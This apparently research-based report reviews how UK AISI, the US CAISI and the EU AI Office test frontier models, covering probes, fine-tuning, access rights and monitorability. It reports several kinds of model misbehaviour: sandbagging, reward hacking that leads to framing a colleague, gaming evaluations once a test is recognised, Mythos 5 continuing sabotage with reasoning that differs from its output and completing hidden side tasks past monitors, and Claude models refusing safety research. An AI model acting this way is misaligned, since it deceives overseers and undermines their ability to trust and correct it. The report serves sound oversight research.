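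The second method adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagger fail. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had reported that sandbagging models frequently improved before getting worse as the noise increased. UK AISI's researchers used a variant of this method and measured the effect with an improvement ratio,

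$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

so a model that rises from 40% to 50% has a ratio of 1.25. In models that had instructions to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. In the game's models, it averaged 1.094 on tests where they sandbagged and 1.038 where they did not. For a model that starts at 40%, that is the difference between 43.8% and 41.5%. The results also varied by more than this from case to case (the standard deviations or errors given are 0.116 and 0.076), so a single ratio would say little about a single model. The method is expensive as well, since it requires running each test many times.

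Sparse autoencoders gave the most ambiguous results. The researchers used published autoencoders for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model from which the red team had made both Cedar and Oak. In the two sandbaggers, some of the most active features had been labelled by an automated system as being about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an analyst might well find suspicious. But a blinded team could easily have accused the ordinary Llama model of sandbagging too, because its most active feature on the same tests was labelled as explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although it had not refused anything.

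One feature, labelled as acknowledging that information might be incorrect, seemed more promising. In Cedar, it was more active on the tests than in ordinary chats, by a larger margin than in the original Llama. But the margin was larger partly because the feature was unusually inactive in Cedar's ordinary chats, and its activity correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was sandbagging. The blue team would also have had to train autoencoders for models whose origin it was not allowed to find out. Taylor and Bloom describe this part of the work as fairly quick and think a more thorough study could make the method look better.

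### Few models and a rushed team

The practice and final games together used ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often any method would work. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model. Running the game inside one institute also meant keeping colleagues from sharing information, and Taylor and Bloom would prefer outsiders to play one side next time. The blue team had too little time before the game to decide which methods to trust, which may partly explain why it was reluctant to rely on probes.

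Some of the benign models may have been performing below their full ability, which the red team had not checked. Training or a better prompt will raise the score of an honest model that is underperforming, just as it would for a sandbagging model. The researchers could have avoided this problem by training the benign models to their full ability beforehand, but real models would not come already trained to that level.

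### Did the models know they were sandbagging?

A more basic objection is that Cedar and Oak may have failed out of habit, unaware that they could do better. The same objection applied to some of the July models. Taylor and Bloom write that the sandbaggers "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, questioning the models could not have produced a confession. The red team could prove that the models underperformed, but not that they were deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe this difficulty.

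A reader of Taylor and Bloom's post called this "a pretty fundamental limitation" and expected substantially different results from models that did understand what they were doing. One of the two agreed and pointed to two other sandbaggers, Tarun and Willow, that probably do understand. Tarun appeared only in the practice game, and Willow was not ready in time for the final game.

Cooney and colleagues later put 11 yes-or-no questions to these models. Cedar, Oak, Tarun and Willow all answered yes when asked whether they had been trained to underperform on certain tests, but so did the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which had not been. Cedar also correctly answered yes when asked whether a secret password changed its behaviour, while the ordinary model answered no. But Cedar answered incorrectly when the question mentioned sandbagging on tests. These answers are too inconsistent to establish what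 information Cedar has about itself.

More realistic sandbaggers could change the results in either direction. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to plan this in its written reasoning, so Taylor and Bloom do not think the game disproves the claim that reading can catch much of today's sandbagging. But it might also resist fine-tuning in ways that a password-locked model does not. The game most closely resembles a dishonest developer training a model to fool its testers.

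The objection has less force against the false alarms. The blue team accused Baobab, Maple and Yew, which were all benign regardless of how realistic the sandbaggers were. The red team had given two of them misleading habits, but Yew behaved just like the reference model, and the blue team still gave it the highest probability of all.

### What the result implies about access

The blue team had the weights of every model and could read any activation, but it still could not tell whether a high probe score meant deception. Its trouble with interpretability in this game therefore came from the methods themselves, not from a lack of access.

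The most effective technique was to train the model on a correct example and then run the test again, which involved no interpretability. The team needed permission to train the model. A developer could allow this through a fine-tuning interface, but the interface would have to accept examples from the dangerous task, such as a worked solution to a hacking exercise, because examples from other tasks did not work on Oak.

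The AI Security Institute concludes that both fine-tuning and probes require deeper access than outside testers often get. Judging by the game, an institute that could get only one kind of access would learn more about a model's real abilities from permission to train it than from its activations. Developers already have both and could do the training themselves before each dangerous-capability test, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends, but an institute would then have to trust that they had done it properly.

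## From white-box control to model transparency: 2026

The UK AISI team that tested probes in July 2025 under the name White Box Control was publishing as the Model Transparency team by March 2026. The new name may date from late 2025, because the institute files its December post on the auditing game under Model Transparency, although it could have added that label later. Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote the July update, leads the team, and Geoffrey Irving advises it.

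UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement that closed in June 2026, doesn't mention the team's old name, but its description of the team suggests a reason for the change. The new name refers to a problem rather than a set of tools. Tests and monitoring may become unreliable as models become less transparent, and the team studies why this happens, for instance because models recognise tests, write unfaithful reasoning or have new architectures. It then looks for ways to detect and reduce the damage, using both white-box and black-box methods.

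The auditing game probably made a wider remit more attractive, since the team there had every model's weights and still accused three innocent models.

### One project in four

The advertisement describes four kinds of project. The first is a benchmark for comparing how well overseers can monitor different developers' models by reading the models' reasoning. The second is training open-weight models to study how misalignment arises. The third is using "activation oracles, sparse auto-encoders or probes" to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss. The fourth is building research software, including some for interpretability. Experience with interpretability helps applicants, but the team doesn't require it.

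Activation oracles, the newest of the three white-box tools, are language models trained to answer questions about activations. For example, after a model answers "96" to a multiplication problem, researchers can record its activations, insert them into the oracle's computation in place of a dummy word, and ask, "Does the model think this answer is wrong?" The oracle replies in ordinary English.

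Researchers can ask an oracle any question, whereas a linear probe detects only the property it was trained on, and an SAE's features have to be interpreted. But a language model generates the oracle's answers, which may be fluent but wrong, so researchers have to check oracles on models whose secrets they already know. The oracle is also usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, so an outsider could not easily build one for a closed model.

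Sid Black, a researcher on the team, co-wrote *vLLM-Lens*, which presents software for running probes, steering and activation oracles. The software ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing tools on a single chip. It can also spread a model over many chips, which the largest open-weight models require, and it works with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. This work suggests that the institute was still interested in interpretability.

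In a post about open-weight models, UK AISI says that some of the team's research needs access to weights.

### A backstop that isn't ready

In May 2026, the team set out its view of white-box methods in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report on overseeing AI that it produced with the institute's Situational Awareness team. *Loss of Oversight* draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities.

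UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things an overseer can watch: a model's activations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. Current methods mostly work, but they depend on features of today's models that may not last. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, developers might adopt architectures that reason in activations instead of text. The experts disagreed about whether such architectures would become dominant.

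White-box methods would matter most in that case. Taylor, summarising the report, calls them "a promising backstop" that is not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Some companies have started to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced tools are still experimental. Taylor also suggests measuring whether a model's internal concepts shift during reinforcement learning, a shift that might make it harder to build white-box tools for the finished model.

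Taylor personally thinks that white-box and other techniques can usually uncover a model's hidden goal if the model is aware of it. He considers this much harder when the model is unaware of the goal, and his examples include the team's most difficult sandbaggers.

The report recommends more work on white-box methods, as well as on training models to be honest, testing them realistically and monitoring their actions. The team's advertisement describes a similar mix.

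### Cheating in training and what follows

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a Claude model that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Such cheating is called reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task. In its most detailed experiment of 2026, the UK AISI team studied how reward hacking leads to this broader misalignment. It had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so it rebuilt the experiment with four open-weight models: Olmo 3 in two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two (20 and 120 billion).

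The models had to write programs that passed a set of tests, and the team deliberately left three ways to cheat. A program could quit early and report success, return an object that compares as equal to any right answer, or add a file that changes how the tests run. The team described the cheats to some models in the prompt and asked them not to cheat. It trained others on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the cheats. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the tests.

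All four models learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt described the cheats. When the information came only from the invented documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

The team then tested the models for misalignment in other situations, such as whether a model would frame a colleague. These are the results for the Olmo models that learned from documents:

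| Model and training run | Average misalignment over all tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The averages come mostly from one test. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the team trained it with no cheats available, so the evidence that cheating made it worse is weak. The larger model became significantly more misaligned than the version trained with no cheats available. But in another version of the experiment, which accidentally combined the prompt and the documents, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned. The team concluded that cheating was easy to produce and that the misalignment was inconsistent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later follow-up by outside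 researchers, reports a similar outcome in its title.

The team used the weights to train the models and then judged what they wrote, but reported no analysis of activations. In some runs, a model reasoned honestly about the problem and then cheated in its answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating. This mismatch between reasoning and answer was more common when training penalised the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, though the team compared only a few runs and did not claim a causal link.

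A reader deleted all the reasoning from one of the team's published models, and the model still cheated in all 20 attempts, so the reasoning seems to have had little effect on whether it cheated.

The team suspected that some models had merely memorised three tricks, while a model that had learned a general inclination to cheat might become more misaligned. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of which a model has learned. Another reader pointed out that researchers might be able to tell from a model's activations, and could also suppress the relevant pattern to see whether the misalignment went away. Lack of access did not prevent the team from trying this, because it had the weights. It may have been sensible to get the misalignment to appear reliably before looking for its cause.

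### Good behaviour on the day of the test

UK AISI also lists "identifying open-weight language models that game propensity evaluations" among the team's recent work. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the chance, rather than what it can do. A model games the evaluation if it behaves better because it recognises the test. The advertisement gives no model names, numbers or methods, so it is unclear whether the team used activations for this work.

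The reward-hacking experiment included a small example of what such gaming could look like. The team added one of 24 short statements to the instructions of a version of Olmo 32B that had learned to cheat. Statements that mentioned an evaluation reduced its misalignment more than statements that told it to behave well. In a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor, its reasoning sometimes mentioned being tested, and the team judged all of those answers aligned. The same statements slightly increased misalignment in a model that had not learned to cheat. The team tested only these two models on few samples and was not confident in the effect.

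On an open-weight model, researchers could try the more direct test that the Alignment Project proposed, lowering test awareness inside the model to see whether it behaves worse. On closed models, the institute has relied on making its tests harder to recognise.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The Red Team, a different group in the institute, tests closed models for misalignment. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported the team's first results on three Claude models in November 2025. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which adds OpenAI's GPT-5.

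The models played a research assistant inside an AI company. They had to help change or monitor another model, or sometimes themselves, and each task gave them a chance to do the work badly on purpose. For example, a model might have to write training data that would make its successor less inclined to preserve itself. The team built the simulation on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the users and computer systems that the tested model interacts with.

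Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but staff read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate.

A model that recognised the test could have produced the same reassuring result, so the researchers measured test awareness. They counted how often a model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, and they asked models directly to tell tests from real use.

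The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Low figures are hard to interpret because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

For the direct questions, the researchers took real coding sessions in which UK AISI staff had worked with Claude, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the simulation. This gave them pairs of transcripts with similar tasks, one real and one simulated. The best model identified the simulated transcript 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated surroundings were evidently convincing, but all the models still judged the sabotage tasks themselves to be more test-like than ordinary coding work.

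That may be impossible to fix by improving the simulation. Few real users ask a model to retrain its successor, so a capable model has reason to be suspicious however realistic the files and messages are.

All of these methods rely on text. Anthropic gave the researchers its models' full written reasoning, but OpenAI did not do so for GPT-5. The researchers did not have the models' activations, so they could not check them for awareness that the text did not show. They acknowledge that the tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

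### Probabilities from a private interface

By June 2026, the institute had somewhat deeper access to one developer's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model and available only to vetted partners. It includes UK AISI's results from a version that Anthropic supplied before release.

UK AISI used new methods to make its tests more realistic, and these relied on a non-public interface that showed the probabilities the model gave to certain tokens. This is grey-box access, though of a limited kind. A tester can use such probabilities to see, for instance, how close a model came to mentioning a test even if it didn't. (The card doesn't explain exactly how UK AISI used them.)

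UK AISI credits these methods for most of the drop in how often models mentioned being tested. Mythos 5 never mentioned it in the ordinary sabotage test. When the institute asked directly, though, the model was better than its predecessors at telling real transcripts from simulated ones, and the new methods barely reduced this ability.

| Test result | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
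|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told real transcripts from simulated copies | 84% | 72% | 78% | 60% |
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| Continued sabotage that was already under way | 14% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The last row comes from a test in which UK AISI wrote the beginning of a transcript so that the model appeared to have started sabotaging the research. Mythos 5 never started sabotage on its own, but it continued it far more often than the other models. In 69% of the continued cases that included reasoning, its reasoning didn't match what it showed the user. The institute could find this mismatch without looking at activations because it had the full reasoning to compare with the output.

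UK AISI says it can't be confident from this approach that good behaviour in its tests will continue after release, because there is evidence that models can act to some extent on test awareness they do not express. In the same document, Anthropic, which has access to the model's activations, reports looking for such unexpressed awareness.

### How hard Mythos 5 is to monitor

The system card also includes UK AISI's tests of how well an overseer could monitor Mythos 5. The tests had some urgency because technical errors had exposed the model's reasoning to training in a small fraction of episodes, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to make that reasoning look harmless.

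In the first test, which used UK AISI's ControlArena library, Mythos 5 had to complete a main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Against a weak monitor that saw only the model's actions, Mythos 5 completed the side task more than 60% of the time. The monitor's AUROC was below 60%, not much better than guessing. A more capable monitor did substantially better but still missed some attacks.

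Mythos 5 could often do both tasks without any written reasoning. An overseer can then monitor only the model's actions, although attacks made without reasoning were often less subtle.

The second test measured whether the model could control its own reasoning. It had to answer difficult exam questions while following a rule about what it wrote in its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can do this could also leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Mythos 5 followed the rule 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos Preview. The results depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. UK AISI gave Anthropic a better prompt than the one it had used for Opus 4.8, and with that prompt Anthropic's own tests also found much more control in Mythos 5.

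UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed about recent Opus models but thought that Mythos 5 was about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was worse than the preview at hiding side tasks. UK AISI's second test also supports Anthropic's view, because the preview had more control over its reasoning. The institute's claim that Mythos 5 is harder to monitor than the preview therefore depends on the ControlArena results. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the two organisations using different tasks and monitors, which is plausible. The evidence that Mythos 5 is harder to monitor than Opus 4.8 is much stronger.

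Models also seem to be getting harder to monitor. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at hiding side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

UK AISI does not report using activations in these tests. Activations might have helped most where Mythos 5 worked without written reasoning, though a probe might not have worked there, given how the institute's probes performed in the auditing game. Testing one on the same transcripts would still have shown whether activations added anything to a good monitor of the model's actions. The institute also had little time, which was one reason it drew no conclusions from its attempt to test whether the model would cheat on impossible tasks.

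### Counting the output

UK AISI's blog gives a rough idea of how much of the institute's work involves looking inside models. On 25 November 2026, it listed 33 posts from 2025 and 41 from 2026. One of the 2025 posts, the July introduction to white box control, mentions white-box methods, interpretability, or reading or changing activations in its title or one-line summary. None of the 2026 posts do.

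A looser rule that also counts posts about work known to cover such methods at length adds the auditing game in 2025 and the oversight report in 2026, bringing the totals to two posts out of 33 in 2025 and one out of 41 in 2026. These numbers are too small to show a decline, but white-box work was clearly a minor part of what the institute publicised in both years. By comparison, at least seven posts from 2026 are about measuring models' hacking abilities.

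The blog leaves out a good deal, including the reward-hacking experiment and the institute's main studies of probes. A list of individual studies from 2026 with published results and UK AISI staff among their authors gives white-box methods a larger share:

| Study | Models | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues' comparison of lie detectors | Open | Activations and text |
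| Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 probes | Open | Activations |
| Reward-hacking experiment | Open | Training and text |
| Alignment case study | Closed | Text, with full reasoning from Anthropic's models only |
| Alignment tests of Mythos 5 | Closed | Text, full reasoning and some token probabilities |
| Monitorability tests of Mythos 5 | Closed | Text and full reasoning |

Two of the six studies use activations. The list covers only studies that bear on deception, misalignment or monitoring, so it overstates the share of white-box work in the institute as a whole. It also gives a two-person project the same weight as a large one. Neither count measures staff time or money.

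### Retreat or wider use?

UK AISI's work in 2026 can be read as a retreat from interpretability. The team dropped "white box" from its name soon after a blind test in which its own staff did not find its probes convincing. Its largest experiment of the year did not examine the internals of any of the models it had trained, and the institute's tests of closed models relied almost entirely on text.

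The other reading is that the institute stopped treating interpretability as a separate programme and now uses it where it might answer a question about oversight. The institute does not appear to have abandoned the field, since its staff compared lie detectors on 32 models, helped build faster software for reading activations, and advertised for people to work on oracles, autoencoders and probes.

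The second reading fits better, at least for open-weight models. UK AISI also has a good reason to put much of its effort into text. It describes its access to reasoning traces from several developers as unique. A university with enough computing power can study an open-weight model's activations but cannot get those traces. Comparing how easily different companies' models can be monitored is therefore work that few others could do, the kind the institute's founding paper said it should look for.

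The institute may have left activations out of its closed-model tests because it lacked access to them or because it did not yet trust the tools, and the evidence fits both explanations. The studies that used activations were all on open-weight models, which is consistent with a lack of access, but the system card doesn't say whether the institute asked Anthropic for activations.

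## What other governments have done: 2024 to 2026

The American centre, CAISI, tests Chinese models whose developers publish the weights, so it doesn't need a company's permission to look inside them. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has had the legal power to demand access to closed models since August 2026.

### The American centre

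The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. Its latest name follows a September 2026 order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Nearly all its published tests date from its time as CAISI.

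According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is currently responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of "adversaries" and looks for security flaws in the adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour.

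White-box methods could help most in the search for backdoors, because a tester who only tries prompts can easily miss the trigger. There was no reliable method for finding such triggers when Irving and colleagues described the problem in 2025, but a public body with a duty to look for backdoors has a strong reason to develop one. The remit doesn't specify any methods, so white-box work is possible but not guaranteed.

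The centre depends on companies for access to closed American models. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release, "targeted research", and the option of working in classified environments. Any of these could involve a model's internals, but the only special access the announcement mentions is to versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website the same month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

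The centre probably has the expertise, since its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But it is short of money and staff. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. (The Associated Press's budget figures imply a funding gap of about eight times.) With new models arriving every few weeks, a small team may have little time for experimental methods, however much access it has.

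### Tests of models with published weights

The centre has published assessments of several Chinese models:

| Model | Date of test or report | What the main published findings cover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Capabilities compared with Chinese and American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Capabilities compared with the best models |
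| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capabilities, refusal of sensitive biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking ability and safeguards |

All these findings could come from black-box tests. It is not established whether the centre also used white-box methods on any of the five.

Much of this work measures how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST plots models on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. For two models with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$,

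$$\frac{\text{odds}_B}{\text{odds}_A} = 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}$$

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve the task about 91% of the time. A model rated 100 points higher would solve it only about 64% of the time.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. This estimate reflects how the model performed in tests, which may understate what it can do. If the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the true gap would be smaller. There is no sign that it was, but American testers could check by fine-tuning the model, as UK AISI's blue team did in the auditing game, because its weights are public.

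The GLM-5.2 assessment also shows the limits of testing an open-weight model only with prompts. CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. It seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But the jailbreak tests used only prompts, and CAISI warns that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

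Measuring that danger requires changing the model, as Che and colleagues did in their tampering study. The centre could run a similar test on GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its weights. The government would learn more about what a determined attacker could do from that test than from another set of jailbreak prompts.

The test of Kimi K3 is a less clear case. UK AISI and CAISI ran it together, and the main results come from ExploitBench, which tracks how many steps towards a working attack a model completes. The model scored 32% and did better than GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to NIST. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the two institutes published their assessment four days before the developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. They may therefore have had only the access of an ordinary user.

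Model size is another obstacle. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government can afford the chips, but it also needs engineers to set up a model of this size and record its activations. UK AISI's software for spreading a model over many chips would help.

The weights of GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models were available, so if the centre did no white-box work on them, the more likely reasons are a shortage of staff, doubts about the methods, or a narrower aim, since a report meant to show how far China is behind does not need to explain what happens inside its models.

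It is also possible that the centre did the work and kept it secret, particularly if it was looking for backdoors. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. But the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports appeared in July, and NIST has since published an item on GLM-5.3, a model from August. The restriction either didn't cover foreign models or didn't last. The public record contains much more about the centre's tests of Chinese models than about its tests of American ones.

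### Research outside the evaluations

The rest of the centre's published research is mostly about measurement. NIST lists one report on the statistics of language-model evaluations and another on the difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment. It also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit known for software that lets people analyse data they cannot see. Such software might one day let an institute run a probe on a closed model without receiving its weights, though it is unclear whether the agreement covers this.

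*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. It is unclear whether the programme has begun or awarded any money.

### Europe's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. The office may check whether a company is complying with the Act if the information the company has supplied is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

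The Commission may then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access faces a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this right to request access as the most significant part of the Commission's power to evaluate models.

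Article 92 mentions neither weights nor activations. Source code alone would be little use for interpretability, because it describes the layers and how they connect but not what the model learned. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" could cover weights and activations, but a company could dispute that reading.

The European Commission settled much of this in July 2026, less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says a request may include APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The article doesn't use the words "activations" or "gradients", but a running model's state includes its activations, so inspecting it would allow probing and modifying it would allow steering.

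Access may extend to everything the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off any logging of what the testers do. Switching off logging would help with sandbagging tests, because a developer that knew which probes the Commission was using could train its next model to evade them.

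On paper, this goes further than anything UK AISI is known to have received from a company. But the regulation also requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission must specify in each decision what it wants and by when. Immature methods could weaken the legal case for access. If the Commission asked for activations to run a deception probe, the company could cite UK AISI's auditing game, in which high probe scores did not convince the investigators, and argue that the test is too unreliable to justify the security risk. A request for fine-tuning would be easier to defend, because fine-tuning was the most effective technique in that game.

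A company might also argue that a regulation meant to set out detailed arrangements cannot add weights to what the Act lists. This argument may well fail because the Act's wording is broad, but it could cause delay.

Even if a company stalls, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings when it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and makes a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

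Finding people to do the work may be harder. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with the company, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers, so the rule makes them harder to appoint, though it does not automatically exclude them.

### What the Code of Practice says about activations

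A second route uses testers whom the companies appoint. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, evaluation teams will get "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", access to its activations, gradients, logits (or other raw outputs) and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Logits are the token scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent external evaluators.

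The strength of this commitment depends on the phrases "including" and "as appropriate". The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, which on its own would make activations, gradients and logits compulsory. But "as appropriate" comes directly after "including", so the minimum applies only where such access suits the evaluation. The company makes that judgement first, and under the code it should weigh the risk to the model's security. A company could therefore sign the code, show an evaluator only text, and claim that text was adequate for the risk in question. The AI Office could challenge this claim when it checks compliance.

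Appendix 3.4 of the code does not mention fine-tuning among the forms of access, but Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to minimise the risk of sandbagging and names fine-tuning as one way to do it. An external evaluator could reasonably argue that access isn't adequate if it rules out a technique the code itself recommends. Appendix 3.2 does not include probes or other interpretability methods among its examples. Elsewhere, the code's example of a technique for increasing transparency is reasoning text that represents the model's "inner workings". Such text is useful only to the extent that the reasoning is faithful.

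Some of the code's other terms would help evaluators trying white-box methods. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to evaluate most systemic risks, whereas UK AISI in 2024 aimed to report its first automated results within two weeks. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and engineering support. Companies may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

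A company is exempt from using external evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. It is also exempt if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a sufficient search, so a shortage of qualified testers could leave a model with no external test.

Under the code, any suitably qualified person or organisation that is independent of the company can fill this role, not only a government body. An institute such as UK AISI could plausibly qualify, which would give it an argument it lacks under British law for requesting activations.

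### Requests for information before inspections

In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission still relied on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, but they had not yet discussed access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Among European authorities, only UK AISI had tested Mythos directly. It had no legal powers, but it had spent more than two years building relationships with developers and a team that could do the tests, which is probably why it got further than the Commission.

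The powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the companies, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

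These requests are for documents and answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission could next conduct an evaluation under Article 92. It is unclear whether the Commission has requested access to any model under that article, let alone to its activations.

At the end of the year, the office was still working out how to run deep evaluations. In July it held a workshop with 19 organisations on how to score outside evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the discussion. In November the office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", which would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what this access should cover and suggests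 internal models, training data, deployment logs and incident records. It doesn't mention activations or weights, but the list is illustrative, and many employees who work on a model can read its activations.

The AI Office may also need more staff to use this access well. A policy document on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports a call to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. According to European Commission guidance on the Act, the office has put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. It is unclear whether any of the tender pays for white-box research.

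### The other institutes and their network

Less is known about white-box work at the other national institutes. Canada's institute helped start the Alignment Project, a fund that pays for at least one project on probing and steering, and Australia's joined later. Their support for the fund doesn't show whether either institute has its own researchers doing such work.

Japan's institute approaches the subject through incident response. In its guidance, Japan AISI argues that ordinary procedures for computer incidents are inadequate for AI, partly because nobody can observe why an AI system made a decision. An organisation that cannot tell why a system failed may have to shut down far more than necessary. The institute therefore includes "observability" among its criteria for judging AI systems, alongside the ability to contain them. Better interpretability would clearly help meet this criterion,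 but good logs of a system's inputs, outputs and actions might satisfy much of it, so the criterion is not a call for interpretability.

It is unclear whether the institutes in Singapore, South Korea and France do or fund white-box research. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, according to Mondaq. France's EU membership does not give its institute the Commission's powers.

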